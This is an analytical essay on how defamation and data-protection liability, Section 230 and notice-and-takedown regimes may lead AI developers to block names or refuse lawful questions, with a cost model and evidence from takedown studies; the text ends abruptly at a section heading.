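# How litigation threats shape which people and topics AI models protect

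## How a legal claim can change what a chatbot says

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sometimes give false and damaging answers about real people and companies. Since 2023, people have sued the chatbots' developers over invented crimes, invented lawsuits and mistaken identities. Other claimants object to copies of their voices or faces. A developer that receives such a complaint can pay, fight, try to correct the system, or stop the system from dealing with the matter at all. Search engines and social networks have at times made a similar choice to the last one, removing lawful material because keeping it up was not worth a dispute.

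Two claims extend that history to chatbots. One is that legal exposure causes over-refusal, meaning that a model refuses lawful requests its developer's own rules would allow. The other is that legal exposure causes uneven protection, meaning that models protect some people better than others from falsehood, imitation or scrutiny, depending more on who can threaten a lawsuit than on who faces the harm. Either claim could be true without the other. A model might refuse far too many questions about everyone, or it might refuse almost nothing except questions about one litigious mayor.

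It is hard to show that a legal threat changed what a chatbot says. If a chatbot declines to discuss someone's criminal record, the developer may have received a lawyer's letter, its staff may care about privacy, or training may have made the model too cautious. An outside observer would see the same refusal in each case.

### Why chatbots invent facts about people

A language model, the program inside a chatbot, writes by predicting which fragment of a word comes next. During training, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of writing and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well. It answers questions the same way, and this basic procedure doesn't look up facts. The likely continuation is usually true for a famous person, because thousands of passages agree. When few documents mention a person, the model has little information to draw on but still produces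 a fluent sentence.

False statements by chatbots are usually called hallucinations. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, gives the example of a user who asks which crimes a certain professor has been convicted of. Because the question presupposes crimes, the chatbot may well invent some. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a lawsuit in which a man alleged that Microsoft's Bing had mixed facts about him with facts about a convicted man of a similar name. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, use the word "hallucinate" but add that it anthropomorphizes software, which does not act consciously or with purpose. This matters because American defamation law often depends on what the defendant knew.

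If a web page contains a false statement, the owner can delete the page or a search engine can drop the link. A chatbot generates a false statement for one user at one moment, from parameters that also produce its other answers, and no single parameter contains the sentence. The Congressional Research Service notes that even the same prompt can produce different outputs on different occasions. A developer that blocks one false sentence therefore leaves its paraphrases untouched, and nobody has a list of all the questions that would produce the falsehood again.

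The activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google gives some idea of the difficulty. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) listed 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI tools produced between August and October 2025, after he had written to the company twice. The claim that he was involved in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol appears four times in two weeks. A nonexistent ex-wife appears twice, first as a victim of abuse and then as a victim of stalking. Other statements appear only once, such as that he shot a man in the leg and that he lied about serving in the military. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

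Deletion works somewhat better when a chatbot searches the web and summarizes what it finds, because the developer can exclude a bad page. But the summary may still contain claims that appear on none of the pages. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a Munich court found this to be true of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results, in May 2026.

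A developer that wants to change what its chatbot produces can intervene at several points:

- Training: the developer adjusts the model itself, for instance with examples that reward an admission of ignorance about obscure people.
- System instructions: the developer places standing text ahead of every conversation, such as a rule against speculating about crimes.
- Output filters: separate software checks an answer on its way to the user. A name block, which stops a response when a particular person's name appears, is one of these.
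- Retrieval blocklists: the developer bars the chatbot from drawing on certain sites or pages.
- Usage policies: the developer forbids users to request certain things and can suspend those who do.
- Withdrawal: the developer takes a model or a feature off the market.

Training the model comes closest to correcting the source of the error. It is also the least predictable method, because a change made for one person can alter answers about others. Blocking a name is simple and dependable, but it also stops the chatbot from giving the person's job title, discussing their published work, or answering any question about someone else with the same name.

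### Three meanings of protection

People who say that a chatbot "protects" someone may mean that it does not spread falsehoods about them, that it will not generate their face, their voice or a character they own, or that it will not repeat unflattering truths about them. These meanings are easy to confuse because a single block can do all three.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 after an AI-generated answer falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices (Lambert, 2025, *Defamation in the AI Age*). If a developer responded to such a case by making its chatbot refuse every question about lawsuits against contractors, Wolf River would be protected from the falsehood. But the refusals would also protect a contractor whom the attorney general really had sued, and a homeowner who asked about that contractor would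 miss a useful warning.

Shielding people from truthful scrutiny often harms the public, but not always. A private person with a minor conviction from thirty years ago has a decent case for being left alone, while a politician with a recent one does not. Counting a chatbot's refusals can't distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on who gained from the silence and what the user needed to know.

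### Defamation, fault and notice

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or company that harms their reputation. The formal elements vary by place. In Delaware, according to Adams, a plaintiff must allege that a defamatory statement referring to them was published to a third party, that the third party understood it to be defamatory, and that the plaintiff was injured. "Published" here means only that somebody else received the statement. The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), which draws on work by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, treats every response to a user's prompt as a publication.

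A developer could argue that on-screen warnings keep users from taking a chatbot's answers as fact. A Georgia judge gave weight to such warnings in 2025, in a case that OpenAI won. Volokh finds disclaimers unconvincing. In a passage quoted by the UK Human Rights Blog, he argues that a company cannot advertise how well its model does on exams and then tell a court that the output is gibberish. Constitutional free speech protection does not necessarily shield developers from defamation claims either. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) says AI output probably has the same protection as human writing, which has never included a right to defame.

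American plaintiffs must also prove fault, and the standard depends on who they are. A private person or company generally has to show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care over whether the statement was true. A public figure has to show actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The public figure must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and must show that the people in the organization who were responsible for the publication had that state of mind.

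Fault is hard to establish when a chatbot makes a false statement, because no employee wrote it. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may instead consider whether the company was reckless in designing or deploying a model likely to generate falsehoods, or in failing to correct them after notice. Notice is a complaint that tells a company about a specific unlawful or false statement, and it is probably the most direct way to make someone there aware of it. A company that knew only that its model makes mistakes about people may then know that it makes a particular mistake about a particular person.

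The legal effect of such notice is still unsettled. Lambert listed it among the questions the Georgia decision left open. In July 2026 Judge Adams let Starbuck's case proceed, partly because his letters to Google's legal department came before all 22 statements. But Adams had not seen the letters and did not find that Google knew anything. At that stage Delaware plaintiffs need only describe something possible, and it was possible that the letters had identified the statements and reached the right staff.

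Vetrugno explains that under German law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages is liable only after somebody has notified it of a manifest infringement. The Munich court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, so Google is liable for it even without notice. The court also rejected the defense that users could check the sources themselves. The German broadcaster DW reported that the court ordered Google to stop repeating the falsehoods and to pay four-fifths of the costs of the case.

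Where liability depends on notice, a developer has a strong reason to fix errors about people who complain and a weaker reason to look for errors about people who don't. Where liability doesn't depend on notice, the strong reason extends to everyone, at least on paper. American fault rules favor private people over public figures. So if chatbots turn out to treat prominent people more carefully, their ability to send a credible legal threat and pay for a lawsuit explains it better than the text of defamation law does.

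### Accuracy and erasure in Europe

People in Europe can also make a claim that does not require damage to their reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. An individual can demand correction of a false detail, even a wrong date of birth, and in some circumstances can demand erasure. Complaining to a regulator is free, and for serious breaches the regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

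For somebody who cannot afford a libel lawyer, data-protection law looks like a better tool than a libel claim. But it covers only living individuals, so a company such as Wolf River Electric could not use it, and the right to erasure does not apply where freedom of expression and information require an exception. The larger problem is that correction and erasure suit a database, where a clerk can find a record and change it, while regulators have not agreed on what there is to erase in a language model. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in 2024 that language models store no personal data, but the European Data Protection Board concluded later that year that the answer depends on the model. If a developer cannot carry out an erasure request inside the model's parameters, the obvious substitute is to filter the person's name.

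### Section 230 and generated text

In the United States, *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (U.S. Congress, 1996) has kept most disputes over online speech away from the companies that carry it. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If one Facebook user defames another, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. A company has no immunity for content it helped to create, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

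To decide whether Section 230 protects a company, many courts ask whether it materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which a Google search result wrongly linked a man to a case of indecency with a child. Section 230 protected Google because it had only removed spaces and changed the font of other people's text. A chatbot that makes up an embezzlement charge contributes much more to the content than Google did.

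The argument for giving chatbots Section 230 immunity is that a chatbot produces nothing until a user types something, and that it recombines patterns in text other people wrote. Two federal trial courts have held that Section 230 covers a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, which also come from predictions about words. The analogy is reasonable when a chatbot repeats a falsehood from a website, but it seems weak when the chatbot invents one. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) cites Volokh's objection that immunity for invented falsehoods would also leave the victim with no one to sue. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, told the Washington Post in 2023 that it would not be a defense for content that ChatGPT creates. The law professor Jess Miers agrees that developers at least partly create the output, but tells Reason that liability is hard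 to justify when a user deliberately got around reasonable safeguards.

Courts have said less than commentators about whether Section 230 protects AI-generated text. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to apply it where Meta's AI tools had allegedly written some of the text of fraudulent investment ads. On the same day he applied it in a companion case where Meta had allegedly only amplified such ads. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) compares the rulings and reports a less noticed development, that the judge also dismissed the first case in June because federal securities law barred it. The best-known ruling against immunity for generated text is therefore an early-stage decision by one trial judge, in an advertising case that the plaintiffs later lost.

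Defendants' behavior is perhaps better evidence. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 in the Georgia case but chose not to. The paper suggests that the company saw no reason to risk a damaging precedent when it could win on ordinary defamation law. Google's motion against Starbuck addressed publication, malice and damages, but not Section 230. Some lawyers, including the firm Crowell & Moring in *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, still think the defense could work. The firm cites a 2024 ruling that a website keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate posts, though moderating posts is very different from writing them.

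Section 230 may now give less protection even to the developers it covers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, ruled that the statute is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, their running coverage at the website Techdirt, call this a huge deal because they think the law's whole value lay in getting bad cases dismissed as early as possible. If they are right, a company that the law protects from liability can still have to pay for much of the lawsuit.

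## When blocking is cheaper for a developer than answering

A developer loses almost nothing when its chatbot refuses to discuss a mayor. The voter who asked may lose something important, but she can't realistically sue over a refusal, whereas the mayor can sue over a false answer. Legal scholars worked out the consequences of this imbalance long before chatbots existed, because booksellers and web hosts face a similar one.

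### From chilling effects to collateral censorship

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the source of the actual malice rule, the US Supreme Court worried that people would hold back true criticism of officials because they doubted they could prove it in court or feared the expense of trying. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer developed a general theory of such "chilling effects" in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). As Penney recounts in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), Schauer treated them as a kind of deterrence. The law scares people away from lawful speech because a judge may mistakenly rule it unlawful, however sure the speaker is, and because even a successful defense costs money.

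Penney doubts that people behave this way, because experiments in psychology suggest that they often don't weigh costs against benefits, and many don't know the law well enough to fear it. This criticism seems weaker against a large AI developer, which employs lawyers to know the law and estimate its exposure. Penney also argues that a threat chills more when it is personal. If that holds for companies, a letter about one named client should have more effect than knowing in general that somebody might sue.

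A company that carries other people's speech has even less reason to take a legal risk than the speaker does. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, takes up the term "collateral censorship", which the law professor Jack Balkin used in 1999. It occurs when one party suppresses another's speech for fear of liability for carrying it. Any liability for speech suppresses some speech, but Wu's concern is that the carrier will suppress more than the original speaker would have.

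Someone who posts an angry review of a contractor may want to warn others, build a reputation or get revenge. The website gets none of those benefits. It earns advertising revenue from all its reviews together, so deleting one barely changes the total. The reviewer also knows what happened and probably has evidence, while the website has a complaint and little time to assess it. In principle, the reviewer could pay the website to take the risk. Wu thinks that bargaining over each post would cost too much, and a promise to cover the website's losses is worth little if the reviewer has no money.

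Kreimer (2006) writes in *Censorship by Proxy* that it is "almost always cheaper to drop a marginal website than to employ counsel." A cautious company may drop a customer as a form of insurance, even when the expected loss is no greater than the expected revenue. It is also likely to remove too much. Where an author could edit one sentence, a web host may find it easier to take down the whole site. In one Pennsylvania case, internet providers blocked about 1.2 million innocent websites while complying with demands about 400 addresses.

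Complainants can exploit this. Kreimer quotes a *Forbes* article's advice for companies that dislike a blogger: threaten to drag the blogger's web host into a defamation suit. The article admitted that the host wasn't liable, but said the host might cut the blogger off anyway to avoid the hassle.

AI developers don't fit Wu's theory perfectly, since a chatbot composes its answers rather than just passing on a customer's text. Wu argues that companies with an original speaker's incentives should face an original speaker's liability, and that courts wrongly focus on who "made up" the content. A developer's software makes up the content, but nobody at the company was trying to warn anyone about the mayor. A developer can therefore be as legally exposed as a newspaper while caring as little as a web host whether any particular sentence appears. Wu wrote before modern chatbots, so I am extending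 the theory, but I see no obvious reason why it would fail here.

Competition limits how much a developer can refuse, because people stop using a chatbot that won't answer them. But the limit is weak for individual names, since few people would change chatbots over one mayor. Kreimer similarly points out that an internet provider that blocked all pornography might lose many customers, while one that quietly failed to connect to a third of the sites might not.

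### A simple rule for blocking a name

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to block a person's name for the next year. Blocking saves it money if:

(queries × value per answer) + fixed cost of a block < chance of a claim × cost of a claim

- Queries: the number of questions about the person that the chatbot would otherwise answer that year.
- Value per answer: what one answer earns the developer, including any goodwill from the user. It is not what the answer is worth to the user.
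- Fixed cost of a block: the staff time needed to add the filter, test it and maintain it.
- Chance of a claim: the probability that the person brings a legal claim that year if the chatbot keeps answering.
- Cost of a claim: the average cost of such a claim, including lawyers, staff time, bad publicity and any settlement or damages.

The left side is the cost of blocking and the right side is the expected cost of answering. The rule assumes that a block removes the whole legal risk and that the developer cares only about average costs. A more cautious developer would block at a lower expected cost of answering.

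The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of any company's real costs. In them, an answer earns one cent and a block costs $500.

| Person | Queries | Cost of blocking | Possible claim | Expected cost of answering | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| Private person | 200 | $502 | 0.1% chance of $100,000 | $100 | No block |
| Mayor whose lawyer has written | 20,000 | $700 | 20% chance of $200,000 | $40,000 | Block |
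| Head of state | 50 million | $500,500 | 1% chance of $1 million | $10,000 | No block |

The developer keeps answering questions about the head of state because those answers bring in $500,000, so blocking them would save money only if the chance of a $1 million claim exceeded 50%. It keeps answering questions about the private person because she probably won't sue, even though a chatbot is more likely to make mistakes about her than about a head of state.

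The developer blocks the mayor's name mostly because of the lawyer's letter. If the mayor had only a 0.1% chance of bringing the same claim, answering would have an expected cost of $200 and the developer wouldn't block the name. Blocking becomes cheaper once the chance passes 0.35%, so the letter can change the decision without making a lawsuit likely. A weak claim can also be enough. If the developer were certain to win but had to spend $10,000 on its defense, a 20% chance of a suit would still have an expected cost of $2,000, almost three times the cost of blocking.

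On these numbers, an obscure person with a lawyer could get a block too. For the private person in the table, blocking becomes cheaper than answering once the chance of a claim exceeds about 0.5%. But obscure people are less likely to get as far as hiring a lawyer. Only 200 queries a year are about her, all in other people's private conversations, so she may never find out what the chatbot says. If she does, she may not be able to afford a lawyer.

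The rule therefore predicts that blocks will fall mainly on moderately known people who complain. They are prominent enough to discover the problem and threaten a lawsuit, but not so prominent that the developer would lose much traffic by blocking them. Blocking someone who posed the same legal threat as the mayor would be cheaper than answering as long as they drew no more than about 4 million queries a year. The prediction would be wrong if developers mostly blocked people who had never complained, or the most famous people in the world.

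The developer's one cent also leaves out most of what an answer is worth. If answers about the mayor are worth more than about $2 each to the people who ask, the block costs those people more than it saves the developer. Somebody deciding whether to vote for the mayor might pay that much, though somebody checking the mayor's birthday wouldn't. This comparison ignores the harm false answers do to the mayor, which the block prevents. If most of the answers were false, blocking them could be good for everyone.

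A developer also has reasons to resist a cheap block. Granting one request may invite others, so a company might rationally spend $50,000 fighting a weak claim to discourage the next 50. A block can also embarrass both the company and the person who asked for it if journalists discover it. But once engineers have built a filter for one name, adding a second costs very little, so $500 may be too high for every block after the first.

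### When correcting the model wins

The developer could instead try to make its answers about the person more accurate. It would then pay for the correction and for whatever legal risk remained, but would keep the revenue from answering. Correction wins when:

cost of correction + (remaining chance of a claim × cost of a claim)

is less than both the cost of blocking and the expected cost of leaving the system as it is.

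If $20,000 of work reduced the chance of the mayor's claim from 20% to 2%, the total expected cost would be $24,000. That is much less than the $40,000 expected cost of doing nothing, but far more than the $700 cost of blocking. A developer without a name filter would therefore correct the model, while a developer with one would block the mayor's name. Even a correction that eliminated the risk would have to cost less than $700 to be cheaper than blocking.

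Suppose that $5,000 of work would reduce the chance of a claim by the head of state from 1% to 0.2%. Correction would cost $7,000 in all, against $10,000 for doing nothing and more than $500,000 for a block. The developer would therefore make the chatbot's answers about the head of state more accurate, but block answers about the mayor.

Correction is more worthwhile when one improvement protects many people. Imagine a million private people, each with a 0.1% chance of bringing a $100,000 claim. The developer would expect to pay $100 million a year in claims, and blocking everybody would cost $502 million. A $20 million training program that halved the risk would save $50 million in claims. This program makes financial sense even before anyone complains, as long as the developer expects that the people its model harms can bring claims.

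Broad refusals can also protect a developer against many claimants. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley warn that liability might encourage systems that say only positive things about people, or that don't discuss people at all. Such systems could withhold truthful information about a sexual predator, or fail students who need to learn about difficult parts of history.

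False praise also carries some legal risk. The same article cites a 1997 California case in which a school administrator's former employers gave him falsely positive recommendations. A student he sexually assaulted in his next job sued them, and the court held that they could be liable. A chatbot that says nothing about the administrator gives a plaintiff much less basis for a suit than one that recommends him, so silence is probably safer for a developer.

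### How the liability rule changes the choice

The chance and cost of a claim depend on the law. A developer with immunity pays no damages, and no settlement to avoid them, but it may still have to pay to get the case dismissed. If dismissal costs $5,000 and the mayor has a 20% chance of suing anyway, the expected cost is $1,000, so a $700 block would still save the developer money. If immunity also discourages the mayor from suing, and the chance falls to 2%, the expected cost is only $100. The developer would then not block the name, but it would also have no legal reason to correct the falsehood.

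In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers what may be the strongest argument for immunity, which is that a chatbot gives users a valuable first attempt at research that they can develop further. This is persuasive when the user is a journalist who checks every allegation before printing it, but much less so when the user is a landlord sorting through 50 applications, who can reject an applicant because of a false answer from the chatbot without ever checking it.

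Strict liability, the other extreme, would make the developer pay for defamatory falsehoods however carefully it had built the system. This would give it a reason to improve answers about all one million private people in the example. But no known method eliminates false statements, so some liability would remain. Henderson and colleagues reject strict liability because they think it could shut down the industry. A developer could instead stay in business by refusing to discuss anyone whose record it hadn't checked.

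The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959), which Wu uses to explain the older law on booksellers. A local ordinance made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what the books contained. The Court struck down the ordinance because a bookseller would stock only what he had inspected, and customers would lose lawful books along with the obscene ones.

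In theory, negligence looks like the best rule for accuracy, because a developer that takes reasonable care makes fewer errors and has a defense when errors remain. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh compares a negligence claim to a claim that a product was defectively designed. The plaintiff would identify a precaution that the company could reasonably have taken, such as checking whether the quotations in an answer exist.

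Blocking a person's name is a precaution against false statements about them, and it costs a developer little. If a court asks only whether the developer could have prevented the falsehood, the answer will nearly always be yes, because the developer could have refused to discuss the plaintiff. To avoid rewarding unnecessary refusals, the court would have to count the useful answers that users lose as a drawback of blocking. Juries may find that hard because those users aren't in the courtroom with the injured plaintiff.

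Henderson and colleagues identify two other bad incentives. A developer worried about negligence might invest in warnings instead of accuracy, then argue that nobody should have relied on the answer. Where liability requires knowledge or recklessness, a developer might avoid investigating its model's errors, because the investigation could become evidence of what its staff knew. Training the model to stop producing a particular kind of falsehood could also create such evidence. They think courts could reduce this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

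Negligence also requires that the developer owe the injured person a duty of care, a legal obligation to be careful. *Negligent AI Speech*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, introduces an essay on this requirement by the law professor Jane Bambauer. It uses the example of a chatbot that wrongly tells someone a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. American courts have been reluctant to impose liability for that kind of mistake. One federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for depicting a deadly mushroom as edible. Henderson and colleagues summarize Bambauer's view as holding that publishers owe strangers no general duty to be accurate.

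Defamation law gives the subject of a false statement a much more established claim than someone who relied on it has, which pushes developers toward refusal. A contractor whom a chatbot falsely accuses can sue the developer, while a homeowner who hires a dishonest contractor because the chatbot refused to discuss him probably has no claim.

The last option is liability that begins with notice. American law traditionally treated bookstores and libraries roughly this way, holding them liable only if they knew or had reason to know that they were distributing something defamatory. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh tentatively argues that refusing to act on notice of a particular falsehood may amount to actual malice under existing law. Companies would need what he calls a "notice-and-blocking" system, loosely similar to copyright's notice-and-takedown system. A person complains, and the company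 stops the chatbot from repeating the false allegation.

Volokh's proposal sensibly targets the allegation rather than every mention of the person, but the cheapest filter may block every mention. A narrower filter has to recognize the allegation in many different wordings without also stopping true statements on the same subject. Suppose this filter costs $5,000 and leaves a 2% chance of the mayor's $200,000 claim. Its expected cost is $9,000, compared with $700 for blocking the name. Unless the law or public pressure makes the broader block more expensive, the developer has a reason to choose it.

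Notice also changes the calculation for the million private people. Suppose only 500 of them discover a falsehood and complain, and each then has a 20% chance of bringing a $100,000 claim. Those claims have an expected cost of $10 million, so the $20 million training program no longer pays for itself. Blocking all 500 names costs $251,000. The developer can address all of its legal exposure without making the model more accurate for the other 999,500 people.

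Some complaints will also be false. Wu warns that a company that becomes liable once it is notified may remove whatever people complain about without checking whether the complaint is valid. There are surprisingly few old cases against booksellers and other distributors, and Wu suggests this may be because most distributors complied when someone objected. Chatbot developers could do the same, and if they quietly accept most demands, court records will contain little evidence of it.

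The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* proposes conditions that would discourage some of these complaints. The complaint would have to identify the exact prompt and output. The statement would have to be a specific factual allegation that has no traceable source and that the user neither requested nor supplied. These conditions would make it harder for a politician to suppress an accurate summary of a news story. But a developer could still voluntarily grant a bad request, because proving a complaint deficient may cost more than blocking.

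### The case for holding developers liable

Blocking too much hurts users, but blocking too little also causes harm, and most of it falls on people other than the developer. The private person in the example brings in $2 a year. If one of the 200 answers about her falsely tells an employer that she embezzled money, she could lose a job worth $60,000. Without liability, the developer has almost no financial reason to spend even $100 to prevent this.

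Competition won't necessarily fix the problem, because users can only punish errors they notice. Henderson and colleagues point out that a chatbot's false accusations look like its true ones, complete with invented quotations from reputable publications. An employer who rejects an applicant over a false accusation may remain satisfied with the chatbot. Competition gives developers a stronger reason to be accurate about heads of state, whom millions of users ask about and can easily look up elsewhere.

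Immunity would also leave the applicant with no one to sue, since no human wrote the accusation. A block can stop future users from seeing the accusation, but it doesn't compensate her for the lost job or correct what the employer already believes.

Collateral censorship is therefore a drawback of liability, but not a conclusive argument against it. Wu notes that some scholars accept that liability for internet companies will remove lawful speech and still think the protection for victims is worth it. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh also acknowledges that allowing any claims over AI output will lead to many more, "sound or not." The disagreement is largely about how many useful answers would disappear for each serious falsehood that liability prevented, and that number can't be derived from the theory.

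Individual lawsuits would also fail to address some of the harm. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell use the term "careless speech" for confident answers that contain errors, misleading references or biased information. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, they argue that its effects on science, education and public knowledge accumulate over time, and that developers should have a legal duty to reduce it. A slightly wrong account of a historical event may mislead thousands of students without defaming anyone alive. Defamation law gives developers a reason to avoid discussing living people, but not to correct an error like this.

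Henderson and colleagues try to keep developers under pressure to be accurate without making them pay for every error. They would disregard a developer's state of mind and hold the developer liable only if it hadn't used standard practices for reducing false speech when designing the system. In the calculations above, the $20 million training program would then be worth more than the claims it prevented, because it would also protect the developer against the remaining claims.

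The effect would depend on which practices a regulator approved. The authors suggest requiring companies to respond when notified of persistent errors, with safeguards against false complaints meant to remove true statements. They also suggest that developers might limit what their models say about especially sensitive subjects. If a regulator accepted broad refusals as a standard practice, a developer could qualify for legal protection by answering less, without improving the answers it still gave.

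## How much lawful speech takedown laws removed

Web hosts and search engines have been choosing between defending other people's content and removing it since the 1990s. Many countries regulate that choice through notice and takedown, under which a company keeps its legal protection by removing content after a complaint. The best-known example is the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A copyright owner notifies a company that one of its users has posted an illegal copy. If the company promptly removes the copy, the owner can't hold the company liable for the user's infringement.

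If the theory of collateral censorship is right, these systems should cause over-removal, meaning that companies remove lawful content because of a legal complaint or the risk of one. Researchers have tested this mainly by sending companies bad complaints and by auditing real ones. Neither method measures the share of all removed material that was lawful. Sending bad complaints shows how a company treats them, but not how common they are. Audits count the real complaints that look doubtful, often without establishing whether the material behind them was lawful.

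### Sending companies bad complaints

In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers in the Netherlands and posted on each a famous political essay by the nineteenth-century satirist Multatuli. The essay's copyright had long expired. The group then used different contact details to complain to each provider that the essay infringed copyright, and seven of the ten removed it. Daphne Keller, a lawyer who used to work on removal requests at Google, describes the experiment in a list of over-removal studies at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society.

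Researchers at Oxford ran a smaller version with one British and one American provider, using a passage on press freedom from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). The British provider removed it without question. The American provider asked the complainant for the formal statements that the DMCA requires, some of them under penalty of perjury. With only two companies, the test can't show whether the law or the company caused the difference. But a complainant who has to risk perjury will probably hesitate, and a company with a checklist can easily justify a refusal.

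The most detailed experiment took place in India, where the government issued new rules in 2011. The rules gave a company 36 hours to disable content after a complaint from an "affected person". They prohibited material that was "disparaging" or that could "harm minors in any way", but defined neither term. In *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) describes sending deliberately flawed notices to seven prominent companies, which he did not name. By his count, six over-complied.

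One was a search engine. Dara complained about three websites that appeared in its results for "online gambling", listing only their home pages and identifying no particular unlawful page. The company's lawyers replied after five days that the rules didn't apply to search engines, but the company delisted all three sites anyway. Each had more than 2,000 pages in the company's index. Two of them offered gambling, so part of the complaint may have been sound. But those two also had sections for games of skill such as chess, with no prize money, and the third only published papers on the mathematics of gambling. Dara wrote to all three sites, and the only one that replied said nobody had told it about the complaint.

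News sites were just as indiscriminate. When Dara objected to one reader's comment about the campaign for a separate state of Telangana, the site deleted all 15 comments under the article. Another site received a complaint about a comment supporting legal sports betting, and deleted it and the next seven comments, including a long argument against legalization. The complaint also covered one of the site's own articles about gambling, but the site refused to remove it, replying that the article was "in no way illegal or disparaging in nature." The comparison is imperfect because the takedown rules didn't cover the site's own writing, but the refusal fits Wu's theory that a publisher has reasons to defend its own work that don't apply to a stranger's comment.

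An online shop was the only company that both rejected its notice and left the content up. Dara had complained that a brand of diapers it sold could harm minors, because babies get rashes if their skin stays wet for long enough. He had no medical evidence and calls the notice "completely frivolous". The shop's lawyers rejected it within 36 hours and threatened him with legal action unless he withdrew it. The shop could afford lawyers and earned money from the product.

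Dara counted six of the seven recipients as over-complying, but the correct number may be five. One of the six, a web portal, rejected his notice in writing, but the gambling sites disappeared from its search results anyway. He later heard that the portal might have been using another company's search engine, and that this company had received a similar notice and removed the links. If so, the portal did not choose to remove them. A chatbot that searches the web through another company's index could lose pages in the same way.

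The three experiments tested 19 companies in total, and 14 removed the material. That is a small sample from one period, and it doesn't measure how often people send bad complaints. How much lawful speech a careless company removes depends heavily on that rate. If a company grants every valid complaint and three quarters of the bad ones, and 40 of every 1,000 complaints are bad, then 30 of its 990 removals are wrongful, or about 3%. If 400 are bad, 300 of its 900 removals are wrongful, or a third.

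### Auditing real notices

Researchers studying real complaints have mostly relied on Lumen, an archive to which Google and a few other companies voluntarily send the notices they receive. For an early audit, published in 2006 when the archive was still called Chilling Effects, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter read all 876 notices submitted to it between January 2002 and August 2005. In 31% of them, they found a serious question about the copyright claim itself. For instance, copyright might not have covered the material at all, or the user might have had a defense under fair use, which allows some copying for purposes such as criticism. Nearly 10% of the notices failed to meet the statute's formal requirements.

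By 2013 large copyright owners were using software to find copies and send complaints in bulk. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, collected more than 108 million removal requests from six months of that year, 99.8% of them about Google's web search. They drew a random sample of 1,826, which they and a team of law students checked by hand. They classed 28.4% as questionable. The main problems were these, and a request could have more than one:

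- Compliance with the statute (15.4%): usually, the request didn't properly identify the copyrighted work or the location of the copy.
- Possible fair use (7.3%): the person who posted the material might have had a legal defense.
- Wrong target (4.2%): the material clearly wasn't the work named in the request.
- Wrong kind of claim (2.3%): the complaint concerned something that a DMCA notice can't address.

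A "questionable" request may therefore still have targeted illegal material. One request named the Paramount film *An Officer and a Gentleman* but pointed to a copy of *Anchorman*, another Paramount film, which could easily have been illegal. A British music industry group, acting for the singer Usher, asked Google to delist a copy of the film *The House of Usher*. That copy may also have been pirated, although it didn't infringe Usher's rights. Over two thirds of the requests concerned file-sharing sites, where a careless complaint has a good chance of hitting something illegal.

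But the audit probably missed some bad requests. In 26% of cases the reviewers couldn't examine the material, often because it was no longer online, and they presumed those requests valid unless they found another problem. Google also withheld some of the requests it had rejected.

Google reported granting 97.5% of all requests. If that rate held for the sample, Google rejected few of the questionable requests. Even if every request it rejected was questionable, about 26% of the sampled requests were questionable ones that it granted.

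In a second sample of 1,732 requests, all about Google's image search, the reviewers had substantive concerns about 70.2%. One person had sent more than half the sample, and without that person's requests the figure was 36.8%. Urban, Schofield and Karaganis's *Takedown in two worlds* (2017), the peer-reviewed version of both audits, reports that 31% of web search requests and 70% of image search requests were questionable.

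Urban and colleagues used confidential surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen service providers and notice senders to learn why companies grant doubtful notices, which counting the notices can't show. They report that providers commonly err on the side of removal because they don't want to "bet the company" on a dispute that matters little to their business. This is probably the best evidence in the literature that legal risk itself causes over-removal, since it comes from the people making the decisions, but it doesn't measure how much lawful material they removed.

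### Objections to the audits

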